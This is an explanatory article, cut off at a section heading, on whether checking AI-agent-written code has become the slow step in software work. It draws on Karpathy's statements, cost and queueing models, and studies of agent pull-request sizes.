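# Verification as the bottleneck when AI agents write code: when huge diffs save no time

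## The argument and the terms it needs

A coding agent is an AI system that works through a programming task over many steps, editing files and running commands and tests. Given a request in ordinary English, it may return several thousand lines of code within minutes. Verification is everything people do to get good reason to rely on that code, including reading it, running it, testing it, and occasionally proving mathematically that it behaves as it should. Since about 2025, a number of programmers have argued that verification has replaced writing as the slow step in making software. If they are right, a huge change delivered all at once may save its recipient little or no time.

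### How a change reaches a shared program

Programmers keep most software of any size in a repository, a shared store of the program's files and the history of their changes. They rarely edit the shared version directly. Each programmer works on a private copy and saves progress as commits, which are snapshots of the files with a short note on what changed.

When the work seems ready, the author opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring those commits into the shared code. The main part to look at is the diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. Suppose an online shop gives free delivery on orders above 50 euros, and the owners decide that an order of exactly 50 should qualify too. The programmer replaces a "greater than" sign with "greater than or equal to". The diff shows the old line in red and the new one in green. Programmers measure a diff's size by the number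 of lines added and removed, so this one has a size of two.

Opening a pull request usually starts the test suite, a set of automatic checks that run the program and compare its behaviour with what the programmers expect. One test might place an order for exactly 50 euros and check that the delivery fee is zero. In code review, a person other than the author inspects the change and approves it, asks for revisions or rejects it. A reviewer might notice that the shop's help page still gives the old rule, which no test covers. The author revises the change and the reviewer inspects it again. Each such cycle is one review round. Once the reviewer approves the change, someone merges it, which adds it to the shared code.

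Tests and reviewers both need something to check against. A specification is a statement of what the program should do, such as "orders of 50 euros or more ship free". An oracle is any reliable way to tell whether an output is right, such as a trusted older program or a proof checker. Plenty of software has a vague specification and no oracle, so the reviewer has to rely on judgment. Batch size is how much work an author hands over for checking at one time, which was two lines in the shop example.

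Liquid is Shopify's open-source software for filling web page templates with data. In March 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, described a pull request to Liquid from Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke. It had 93 commits, drawn from around 120 experiments that a coding agent had run semi-autonomously, and it made Liquid 53% faster on benchmarks. Liquid already had 974 unit tests (small tests of single parts of a program), and Willison thought the effort would have been impossible without them.

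A coding agent keeps these steps in the same order but takes over the author's part. It reads the repository, edits the files, runs the tests, fixes what fails, and can also write the commit notes and open the pull request. This makes writing code very fast, but it also means that nobody has come to understand the code by writing it. A human author who has spent hours on a change can answer a reviewer's questions from memory, whereas someone who forwards an agent's diff may know no more about it than the reviewer does.

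Agents can also review code. Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), and one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty review rounds overnight, which is faster than any human reviewer works.

### Karpathy's 2025 talk

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla. In February 2025, he coined the term "vibe coding" for prompting a model and accepting whatever code it returns without reviewing it. That June, he discussed code that has to work in *Software Is Changing (Again)* (Karpathy, 2025), a talk to startup founders and students in San Francisco.

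Karpathy described programming with AI as a loop in which the AI generates code and the human verifies it, accepting or rejecting each result before asking for the next. How much work gets done depends on the speed of the whole loop, so speeding up generation alone helps only until the person becomes the slow part. Karpathy said it is "not useful to me to get a diff of 1,000 lines of code" because "I'm still the bottleneck". The lines come out instantly, but a person must then make sure that they introduce no bugs, do the correct thing and open no security holes.

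One of the two remedies offered in the talk was to make verification faster, mostly with better visual tools. Reading plain text takes effort, but a red and green diff, with one keystroke to accept and another to reject, lets a person audit a change quickly.

The other remedy was to keep the AI "on the leash" by limiting how much it does before a person looks. Karpathy reported being "always scared to get way too big diffs" and working in small chunks, each a single concrete thing. If the request is vague, the model may build something the person did not want, so verification fails and the person has to ask again. Spending a little more time on a precise request makes the result more likely to pass.

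Users can vary how much freedom they give the AI. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, lets them have the model finish the current line, rewrite a selected passage, change a whole file, or work freely across the repository. Karpathy called this range an "autonomy slider" and advised choosing a setting that suits the task's difficulty.

A post from a few months earlier, reproduced in *Coding with LLMs* (Grady, 2025), shows what a short leash meant in daily practice. Karpathy first gave the model all the relevant files, then described the next single change and asked for a few possible approaches with their pros and cons, without code. After picking one, Karpathy asked for a draft, reviewed it with the documentation open, tested it, committed it, and began again. Choosing the approach before any code exists makes the eventual diff easier to judge, because the person already knows which approach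 it should follow. Karpathy reserved this routine for code that mattered to him professionally.

Karpathy's caution came partly from five years of work on Tesla's driver-assistance system. In 2013 a friend at Waymo took Karpathy on a half-hour drive around Palo Alto in a self-driving car, with no interventions. Twelve years later engineers were still working on self-driving. One faultless demonstration is weak evidence of how often a system fails, and Karpathy thought software was tricky in the same way.

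The talk is weak evidence. Karpathy gives no figure for how long checking takes, and he picked 1,000 lines as a round number to make a point. "Not useful" is also vaguer than "saves no time", because he never compared the hours needed to check such a diff with the hours needed to write the same code by hand. The agents of June 2025 were much weaker than the ones programmers used a year later.

### What changed after December 2025

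In October 2025 Karpathy was still sceptical of agents, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they "just don't work". He meant agents that could stand in for an employee, and Willison objected at the time that good coding agents had already arrived. Karpathy had found even those unhelpful, on balance, for nanochat, an 8,000-line program that trains a small chatbot. Its structure was unusual, and the models kept confusing it with patterns that are common online.

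In November, Karpathy did about 80% of his coding by hand and left 20% to agents. In December the proportions reversed, The Decoder reported in *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, places the shift a month earlier and ties it to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5.

According to The Decoder, Karpathy still told people with code that matters to watch the models "like a hawk". Their mistakes were no longer syntax errors, which a computer catches at once, but conceptual ones, in which a model made a wrong assumption and kept building on it. Models also wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do and cut them down as soon as someone asked, so some large diffs are longer than they need to be.

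By April 2026 Karpathy sounded more trusting. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) recalled that during a break in December the chunks of code "just came out fine", however many more he asked for, and said, "I couldn't remember the last time I corrected it." A person who no longer corrects an agent may have found nothing wrong, or may have stopped looking. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes the same passage with one more sentence, "And then I was vibe coding". That sentence is missing from the version on Karpathy's blog, which uses a transcript tidied by an AI model. The code also seems to have been mostly for side projects. The remark is therefore decent evidence that agents had improved a great deal, but weak evidence about how long it takes to check code that a business depends on.

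Karpathy had by then proposed a separate name, "agentic engineering", for that more demanding kind of work. His February 2026 post introducing the term, reprinted in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), calls the work "agentic" because people now write almost none of the code directly and instead direct and oversee agents. It is "engineering" because doing this well takes expertise that a person can learn. In the April interview, he said vibe coding "raises the floor" by letting almost anyone make software, while agentic engineering is for professionals who want the speed of agents without any drop in quality and who remain as responsible for the result as before. They write specifications, supervise plans, inspect diffs and build tests. According to Willison, a person who has reviewed, tested and understood every line is not vibe coding, even if a model wrote all of it.

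A bug in MenuGen, Karpathy's app for picturing the dishes on a restaurant menu, shows what the overseer is for. Customers signed in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, a payment service. The agent matched purchases to accounts by comparing the two email addresses. Many people use different addresses for the two, so they could have paid and received nothing. The code looks reasonable and would pass any test in which the addresses match. Karpathy fixed the bug by tying everything to a permanent user ID, but seeing the need for that takes someone who thinks about how customers behave.

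Karpathy still used the word "bottleneck" in 2026, but for a different step. The slow step in the 2025 talk was checking the lines of code, while in the April 2026 interview it was understanding, which meant knowing what to build, why it is worth building, and how to direct the agents. By then, the tasks Karpathy gave agents had grown from single small changes to whole features. Karpathy made all these statements before joining Anthropic, a move that the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn, 2026) mentioned that July.

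### Four claims

People who say that verification is the bottleneck usually mean several things at once. Separating them helps because evidence for one may not support another.

- (A) Agent-written code is useful only once someone has good reason to rely on it.
- (B) Getting that reason is now the slowest step.
- (C) So a very large change delivered at once saves little or no time.
- (D) Small changes in a fast loop do better.

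Claim A is about what makes code worth having. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, Willison reported being able to produce 10,000 lines in a day, most of which work, and then asked, "Is that good?" Somebody still has to find the lines that don't work. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, concludes that work with agents needs enough specification for correctness to be checkable at all. How much reason we need to believe the code is correct depends on the stakes. For a weekend toy, it may be enough that the code runs.

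Claim B compares the speed of writing code with the speed of reviewing it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) gives the clearest account of how the comparison flipped. Review used to keep pace with writing, though nobody had planned it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write far faster than anyone reads, and people read no faster than before. B is a factual claim, and in a given project the slow step may be something else. For example, the MenuGen demo took a few hours to build, but Karpathy then spent a week setting up logins, payments and hosting, much of it by clicking through web pages.

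Claim C does not follow from B alone, although the word "so" in C suggests that it does. Suppose a programmer would need four days to write a change, an agent writes it in half an hour, and checking it takes a full day. Checking is the slowest step, but the agent still saves almost three days. C holds only if checking takes up most of the time the agent saved on writing, and B doesn't settle whether it does.

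C also assumes that checking a large change means reading all of it. Osmani once advised programmers to review every generated line but has since withdrawn that advice (*The Code Nobody Reads*, 2026). Osmani now holds that every change still needs some review, and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that agents can do part of the reviewing. Litt (2026), in *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, denies that reading diffs line by line is the only way to understand code, and suggests explanatory documents, quizzes and small working models to play with. If methods like these can quickly give good enough reason to rely on a large change, then A is true and C is false.

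Claim D compares small changes with large ones, while C compares a large change with writing the code by hand. If a single large diff saves a team one day and the same work in ten pieces saves two, D is true but C is false. D could also be false, for instance if every piece waits half a day for a reviewer, or if the pieces make no sense until someone sees them together.

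## When handing code to an agent saves time

A very large change saves time only if specifying, checking and repairing it take less time than the agent saves on writing. A few formulas can help show when that is the case. They are based on assumptions, not measurements, and the worked examples use invented numbers unless they cite a study.

### The break-even condition

A person who hands a change to an agent has to specify it, check what comes back and repair what is wrong. A person who does the work by hand has to write the change and check it. Handing it over saves time only if:

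*specifying + checking + expected repair < writing + checking one's own code*

Expected repair is the chance the code needs repair multiplied by the hours a repair takes. The agent's running time counts only if the person sits and waits for it.

Suppose a programmer at an online shop wants a button that exports orders to a spreadsheet. Writing the code by hand would take six hours, and checking it would take one. With an agent, the programmer spends half an hour on the request and two hours checking the result. A one-in-four chance of a four-hour repair adds one expected hour. The expected total is three and a half hours, compared with seven by hand.

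Now suppose the same programmer has to change how the shop's old billing code handles refunds. By hand, this takes five hours, mostly spent working out the existing rules, plus an hour of checking. With an agent, writing the request takes an hour, and checking takes four because the programmer can't judge the diff without working out the same rules first. An even chance of a four-hour repair adds two more hours on average. Using the agent therefore takes seven hours, one more than working by hand, even if it writes the code in a minute.

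Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, state a similar condition but count the errors that slip past review and come back later. In their illustration, a task takes an hour by hand and checking an AI draft takes 30 minutes, but 15% of the drafts hide an error that later takes well over two hours to fix. This brings the average to 51 minutes, a saving of nine minutes per task. A programmer who counted only the time up to approval would report a saving of 30.

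*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, provides times for such a calculation. Experts reported needing 404 minutes on average to do a task, and graders took 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The team then worked out what would happen if an expert tried the model once, reviewed the output, and did the whole task by hand whenever the output was not better than an expert's.

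GPT-5 produced answers 90 times faster than the experts, but the gain shrank to 1.12 times once the team counted the time spent reviewing answers and redoing failed ones. GPT-4o produced answers 327 times faster, but its overall figure was 0.87 times, so using it lost time. Dividing the review time by the time experts took to do the work (109/404) shows that a model has to succeed on about 27% of tasks to make up for the time spent reviewing. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons and GPT-4o only 12.5%. Retrying after a failure saves time only if the model's success rate is above the break-even point. With unlimited retries, GPT-5's gain rose to 1.39 times, while GPT-4o's figure fell to 0.46.

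These models are old, and a current one would succeed far more often. Review time matters more here, because even a model that always won would speed the experts up only about 3.7 times if they still spent 109 minutes on each review. The estimate understates the benefit by assuming that experts redo any work that is less good than their own, even though graders most often described GPT-5's losing answers as acceptable but subpar. It also overstates the benefit by leaving out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

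Programmers can save considerable time with an agent and still feel that checking its code has cancelled the saving. In August 2026, a programmer wrote on threedots.tech about a non-critical feature that seemed simple but grew to 50,000 lines. The code seemed to work, but the risk of an outage was too great to skip reading it. The author writes that even counting the hours spent reading and fixing the code, writing it by hand would not have been faster, though it was tempting to think so. This is one person's impression, with no timings, but it is evidence against the strongest version of claim C from someone who agrees that reading is the bottleneck.

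People near the break-even point may reasonably make opposite choices. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides how much to delegate and how hard to check. In their model, each delegated task brings the same expected gain or loss, so the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in checking skill can determine which. This may partly explain why experienced programmers disagree so sharply about agents.

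Under their cost formula, an error adds to the worker's time only if the worker finds it, because nobody redoes the task otherwise. A worker who cared only about their own hours would therefore never check the agent's work.

### Work that is too expensive to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, study what happens when skipping the check is an option. They compare two costs for each task in the economy. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on people:

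*cost to verify = the checker's wage × the delay before mistakes show ÷ the checker's experience*

The delay matters because someone has to answer for the result until it's clear whether it was right. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, reports an error in milliseconds, while a bad venture investment may take years to show. In the shop, a broken export is obvious as soon as someone opens the spreadsheet, but a mistake in how the code rounds tax might go unnoticed until the annual audit. Experienced reviewers check faster but charge more. If a reviewer is twice as fast at three times the hourly rate, each check costs 50% more.

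A firm will automate a task if that costs less than a human worker, and it can afford to verify the result if the check is worth more than it costs. Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks that pass both tests the verifiable share. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into their "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms still gain by deploying agents on these tasks, because they get the savings immediately, while much of the harm comes later or falls on someone else. Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow, because computing is getting cheaper and human attention is not.

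Verification is a bottleneck in the break-even sum because slow checking delays the merge. It is a bottleneck in a second sense in this model, where the code gets merged on time but nobody has good reason to rely on it. Until the audit, a team in that position would see agents saving a great deal of time.

The model is theoretical and does not include estimates of either cost for software. One of its main quantities, the "measurability gap", is also easy to misread. It is the share of tasks agents can do cheaply minus the share people can affordably check. If agents can do 60% of tasks and people can check a different 60%, the gap is zero, even though agents can do many tasks that people can't affordably check. The verifiable share avoids this problem because it counts only tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can affordably check.

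A larger doubt is whether checking has to run at human speed. A test suite can reveal a mistake within seconds in any behaviour the tests cover. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools for observing agents would make checking easier, but they distrust using one AI to check another because both may miss the same mistakes. Their warning therefore applies best to coding mistakes that tests miss and that take a long time to show, such as the payment bug in MenuGen.

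### What instant code does for the whole job

The break-even condition covers only one change at a time. Programmers also spend their week on meetings, design, debugging and other people's code, and an agent that only writes code doesn't change how long those take.

Amdahl's law, which comes from parallel computing, gives the effect on the whole. If writing takes up a share f of the work and becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by:

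*1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)*

Suppose writing code takes 30% of a 40-hour week, or 12 hours. An agent that writes ten times faster cuts those 12 hours to 1.2, so the week's work takes 29.2 hours, a speedup of 1.37 times. Even if the agent wrote instantly, the other 28 hours of work would remain, so faster writing alone can't produce a speedup of more than 1.43 times.

The speedup depends heavily on f, the share of work time spent coding, and surveys disagree about that share. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers estimated that they spent 29% of the week writing code. *Time Warp* (2025) puts coding at about 11%, which caps the speedup at 1.12 times. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects several surveys and finds shares of 11% to 16% when they list activities in detail, but more than 60% when "coding" includes debugging and reworking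 old code. At 60%, the cap is 2.5 times.

Current agents also debug and run tests, which took up another 14% and 10% of the 21 developers' week. If an agent took over all of this as well as the writing, it would cover 53% of the week and the cap would rise to 2.1 times. People who quote Amdahl's law with a small f, such as the 20% in an O'Reilly article, are describing a tool that only writes code.

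The law also treats the rest of the job as fixed, although an agent can easily add to it. The developers in *Time Warp* spent about 4.4 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and two hours, or about 5%, on pull requests and code review. If coding became instant and review time tripled, they would save 4.4 hours of coding but spend four more hours on review.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same formula to chip design but warns against taking it literally, since real work does not simply run one step after another. The formula can understate the time saved, because a person can start something else while the agent works. It can also overstate the time saved, because a faster agent may change nothing if its output just waits for the next review slot. Data on more than 100,000 developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* still fit the general pattern. AI tools raised the number of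 commits by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%.

### Why size might matter

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) models human effort as the sum of the effort spent specifying, verifying, correcting and breaking up the work, and assumes that each part grows in proportion to the size of the task. Doubling the task therefore doubles the effort. A better agent lowers the effort per line, but the total still grows in proportion to the task. Liang notes that tests or proofs could break this assumption by keeping the effort of verification nearly constant as tasks grow.

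If all the work grows in proportion to the number of lines, an agent that halves the work on 100 lines also halves it on 10,000. Size itself is a problem only if some part of the work grows faster than the number of lines.

The chance of a fault somewhere in a change grows with the number of parts in it. If an agent gets each part of a program right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, ten parts will all be correct about 82% of the time (0.98^10), and a hundred parts only about 13% of the time.

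Splitting the hundred parts into ten batches makes faults easier to find and fix, but it does not make the agent more accurate. The chance that all ten batches are right is still 13%, and the expected number of faulty parts is still two. If a batch of ten fails a test, the fault is probably among those ten parts, and nothing else has been built on it yet. With a single batch of a hundred, there are more parts to search, and later ones may already depend on the faulty one.

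By the same arithmetic, a team can give a more reliable agent larger batches, so a batch that was too risky with the agents of early 2025 may be sensible now. A team that wants at least an 80% chance that a batch contains no faults can ask for up to 11 parts at a time if each is right 98% of the time, 22 parts at 99%, and 223 parts at 99.9%.

The constant failure rate is in dispute. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents' success rates fall on longer tasks roughly as if agents had a fixed chance of failing for each minute that a human would need. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

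Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data are not enough to tell whether an agent's risk of failure declines during a task. A mix of hard and easy tasks, each with its own constant risk, produces a success curve that looks just like one from a declining risk. Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models worked through artificial tasks whose steps a program could check. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause.

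The 13% figure could be too high, because a part that an agent gets right 98% of the time on its own might go wrong more often inside a hundred-part job. It could also be too low, because a coding agent that runs tests as it goes can catch and fix many of its own mistakes. The figure is best read as a warning about how small risks add up.

### How finely to split a change

Interactions between parts of the code are another reason review time grows faster than the size of a change. A reviewer has to read each of the n lines and also think about how they affect one another, and n lines contain roughly n²/2 pairs. Nobody checks every pair, but if the time spent on interactions grows in proportion to the number of pairs, checking the whole change takes an + bn², where a is the time to read one line and b is a small constant for the interactions.

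Now split the work into k equal changes. Each has n/k lines and brings some fixed overhead, c, for opening the pull request, running the tests and getting the reviewer back into the subject. The total cost is:

*an + bn²/k + ck*

Splitting the work into more changes reduces the time spent thinking about interactions but adds overhead. The total time is lowest at k = n√(b/c). For 1,000 lines, with a at 0.2 minutes, b at 0.0003 minutes and c at 12 minutes, the best number of changes is five.

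| Number of changes | Lines in each | Reading (min) | Interactions (min) | Overhead (min) | Total (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 12 | 512 |
| 2 | 500 | 200 | 150 | 24 | 374 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 | 320 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 | 30 | 120 | 350 |
| 20 | 50 | 200 | 15 | 240 | 455 |

The best size for each change is √(c/b), or 200 lines here, whatever the size of the project. A 2,000-line project is therefore best split into ten changes. If a team cuts the overhead from 12 minutes to three, the best size falls to 100 lines. The size doesn't have to be exact, since anything from about 100 to 500 lines achieves most of the gain.

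However, the model overstates the benefit of splitting. It counts interactions within each change but not between changes, and the fifth change can often break the first. If the reviewer has to check each new change against all the earlier ones, checking interactions takes the full 300 minutes again. Five changes then take 560 minutes, compared with 512 for one large change, because splitting has only added overhead.

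Real projects lie somewhere in between. If half of the interactions between pieces still need checking, five changes take 440 minutes, so splitting saves 72 minutes instead of the 192 in the table. The gain depends on whether the pieces are separate, and cutting a tangled change into five consecutive chunks saves very little time.

How often to check on an agent while it works depends on a similar balance. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the best number of steps between checks, and if the agent never makes mistakes, the best plan is a single check at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested intermediate checks with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. The researchers used a model of the expected time to decide when to ask for a check. Participants finished 13.5% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81%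 preferred the intermediate checks. The model was designed for agents that often failed, and early checks would be less useful with a more reliable agent.

### Waiting for a reviewer

The overhead of a change often includes waiting for a reviewer who has other changes to look at. In the simplest queueing model, changes arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary randomly around an average. The average number of days from submission to the end of the review is then one divided by the reviewer's spare capacity, which is the number of changes the reviewer can handle per day minus the number that arrive per day.

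If a reviewer can handle ten changes a day and eight arrive, each change spends an average of half a day with the reviewer, most of it waiting. If arrivals rise by less than a fifth, to 9.5 a day, the average time quadruples to two days. At 12 arrivals a day, the queue grows by about two changes a day, leaving about 40 waiting after 20 working days.

Review delays jump when reviewers are near full capacity because they can't save unused time from quiet hours, and they have hardly any spare time to clear the backlog after a busy morning. An agent can easily push a team to this point, since it raises the number of changes without adding reviewers.

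Large changes also make everyone else wait longer for review. In the general formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, the wait grows as review times become more unequal, even if the average stays the same. If nine reviews in ten take ten minutes and the tenth takes four hours, changes wait about 2.7 times as long as in the simplest model with the same average, mostly because small changes get stuck behind a large one.

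For the same reason, AI help can shorten the average task but lengthen the queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, a task takes 51 minutes on average with AI rather than an hour, but errors occasionally go unnoticed and need a long repair later. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the wait before work starts is 33 minutes when people do the work by hand and 42 minutes with AI. The wait is shorter with AI only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours. Their model also predicts that reviewers under pressure will let more drafts through unread, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others.

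An author who switches to small changes may get work approved more slowly if nobody else switches. In the earlier example, the reviewer receives eight changes a day. If one author splits a change into five pieces, and each needs approval before the next can start, every piece waits behind other people's full-sized changes. The whole set then takes about two days instead of half a day. If everybody splits their work in the same way and the pieces add no overhead, each piece gets through five times faster, so the set still takes half a day.

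### The case for larger units

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue that handing an AI more work at once can save time. They describe a job as a sequence of steps. An AI can do several steps in a row, which they call a chain, and a person checks only the final result. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain until the result passes.

A longer chain fails more often, but it also removes the checks in between. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the AI gets each one right 98% of the time, and every check takes ten minutes. Checking after each step takes about 102 checks, including repeats, or 17 hours. If you check only at the end, all 100 steps are right just 13% of the time. That rate is tolerable because each attempt needs only one check, so the average of 7.5 attempts takes 75 minutes of checking. Splitting the job into two chains of 50 steps,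 with a check after each chain, reduces this to about 55 minutes.

Chaining can make it worthwhile to give an AI a step that a person would do better. If the AI already handles the steps on either side, giving the middle one to a person breaks the chain and adds another check. The order of the steps also matters. In one of the paper's examples, a person needs five units of time to do any step and one unit to manage the AI, which always succeeds on the easy half of the steps and usually fails on the hard half. With ten steps, the best plan takes 30 units if easy and hard steps alternate, and 26 if the easy ones are grouped together.

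Data on which tasks people give to AI in different occupations offer some support for the theory. Steps done by AI tend to cluster together, and a step is more likely to go to AI when its neighbours do. But a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, and the data do not show how long anyone spent checking.

The result depends on the assumption that a check takes the same time however long the chain is. The paper's example is a data scientist who reads a finished report and takes no longer to check it if the AI also fetched the data. If a check instead takes ten minutes for every step it covers, the single chain of 100 steps needs about 126 hours of checking, while checking after each step still takes 17. So with the same agent and the same error rate, large units can take far less time or far more time than small ones, depending on how long the checks take. A programmer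 who can easily check the result by running it is close to the first situation, while one who has to read the diff is much closer to the second.

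## What happens to review as a change grows

Programmers take longer to read larger diffs. Whether reading time grows in proportion to the number of lines, or faster, depends on what reading a diff involves.

### What a reviewer does with a diff

A reviewer has to work out what the change is for, understand the code it affects, look for faults, and judge whether the project should have the change at all. A small change to the online shop is the two-line fix that gives free delivery on orders of exactly 50 euros. A large one lets customers pay in several currencies, and an agent delivered it as a single diff of 3,000 lines in 60 files.

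The purpose of the delivery fix is clear from its title, and both lines serve it. In the currency change, most lines deal with prices, but some rename old functions and others upgrade a library that formats dates. The reviewer has to separate these kinds of change before judging any of them, because renaming a function is correct if the program behaves exactly as before, while a new rounding rule is correct only if it does what the owners want.

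The reviewer of the delivery fix needs to understand one function and check whether the 50-euro limit appears anywhere else. The currency change affects every place where the shop stores, adds or prints a price, including refunds, tax and the monthly reports. If the agent overlooked some of that code, it won't be in the diff, so reading all 3,000 lines would not reveal the problem.

Reviewers of real projects often have to look beyond the diff. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing code that the pull request had not changed. About 6.5% of the comments mentioned such code, which is probably an undercount because the automatic search misses many mentions. In one case, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer pointed to a more commonly used function in a file the agent had not touched. Such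 comments were more frequent in larger repositories, whether an agent or a human had written the pull request.

The delivery fix is easy to check because test orders of 49.99, 50 and 50.01 euros cover nearly everything that could go wrong. If the currency change has to work with five currencies, four ways to pay and three kinds of refund, there are 60 combinations to check, and adding a sixth currency creates 12 more. Two files can also look fine separately but fail together, for example if one stores a price in cents and the other reads it as euros.

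Whether the shop should sell in other currencies at all is a business decision that nobody needs to read 3,000 lines to make. It is the only part of review that the size of the change barely affects, as long as the reviewer does it first. A reviewer who leaves it until last may have wasted a day reading code that gets rejected anyway. Rejecting an agent's diff is at least less painful than rejecting a colleague's, since nobody has spent weeks writing it.

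### Older studies of human review

Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of code review at Microsoft found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change, according to Farrag's survey of the literature. Another Microsoft study, by Bosu and colleagues in 2015, found that the share of useful comments rose over a reviewer's first year and fell as a change touched more files. Limited understanding could explain both patterns, because new reviewers know less about the code and a change to many files requires knowing more. However, the share of useful comments doesn't measure how many faults the reviewers missed.

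Many programmers follow a rule of thumb that a review should cover no more than a few hundred lines. The rule comes largely from a study of reviews at Cisco in the 2000s by SmartBear, a company that sells review software. Reviewers there logged fewer defects per line when the change was larger. They may have run out of attention, but the larger changes may also have contained fewer defects per line, for instance because much of the code was repetitive. Google has published data on its own reviews, and most changes there are small. The data show that a very large company can work in small changes, but not how the same work would have gone in larger ones.

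Later work gives only weak support for the idea that small changes merge faster. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) reports a rank correlation of 0.26 between a pull request's size and its time to merge, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the larger change always takes longer. A plot of 1,000 random pull requests showed no clear pattern, and earlier studies had contradicted one another.

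We can't infer much about the reviewer's effort from this result, though, because the time to merge includes waiting in the queue. The study is better evidence that shortening a change doesn't guarantee a quick merge than that long changes are easy to check.

### How large agents' changes are

People who complain about 1,000-line diffs assume that agents produce them often. Most research on this uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. Researchers usually work with a subset of about 33,600 from projects with more than 100 stars, so several papers that agree may be based on the same pull requests.

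Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 31,268 closed pull requests by agents with 6,135 by people. The median pull request changed 90 lines for agents and 88 for people, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.131). The median number of files touched was three for agents and four for people. Projects merged 76.8% of the agents' pull requests and 82.8% of the people's, so a difference in typical length can't explain why the agents' pull requests were merged less often.

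Despite these medians, an agent might still write more than a person would on the same task, because documentation and tests made up a larger part of the agents' work. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) also warns that some "human" pull requests may have been written by an agent and submitted by a person, which would hide part of any difference. OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of the agents' pull requests and Claude Code only 1%, but an earlier study of Claude Code alone, cited by Pham and Ghaleb, found that its pull requests added more code than people's did.

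*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from popular Python projects. The two groups differed in several ways, including the scope of the changes, but most differences were too small to matter in practice. Agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely. The comparison covers only merged work, so it leaves out any change that was too large for the maintainers to accept.

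In some projects, agents seem to have increased the number of changes rather than their size. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers 33,228 pull requests to vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. As AI tools spread, the rate of merged pull requests rose 21-fold in vLLM and about 18-fold in SGLang. The median number of added lines changed little, from 18 to 19 in vLLM and from 26 to 22 in SGLang. Reviewers on such projects have too many pull requests in the queue, and smaller diffs would do little to help.

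The median pull request in one group of companies grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026, according to *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* by DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity. DX calls this nearly double, but it is a 64% increase. A 72-line change is still small enough to read in one sitting.

Medians don't show the largest changes, which matter most to the argument. *Agentic Much?* (2026) compares individual commits and finds that a quarter of AI-assisted ones add at least 114 lines, considerably more than the equivalent figure for human commits. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction model on about 6,700 of the agents' pull requests from AIDev, a quarter of which changed more than 324 lines.

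*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub figures showing that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026. If a quarter of these were also longer than 324 lines, that would be more than four million long changes a month. The real share could be quite different, since the 324-line figure comes from 2025 agents working on popular projects.

Data on pull requests also leaves out many of the diffs Karpathy was talking about. A programmer may get 1,000 lines from an agent, throw them away, ask for something simpler, and open a pull request with only the 90-line replacement. Some teams no longer open pull requests at all. Zed, which makes a code editor, built Delta, a tool in which people review changes while talking to an agent, and turned off pull requests for Delta's own code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* notes that 33 people had committed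 570 changes there by mid-September 2026. None of those changes would appear in a dataset like AIDev.

The typical agent pull request is therefore not huge, but a substantial minority are long. How often programmers receive a huge diff at their own desks is unknown.

### Whether projects merge larger changes less often

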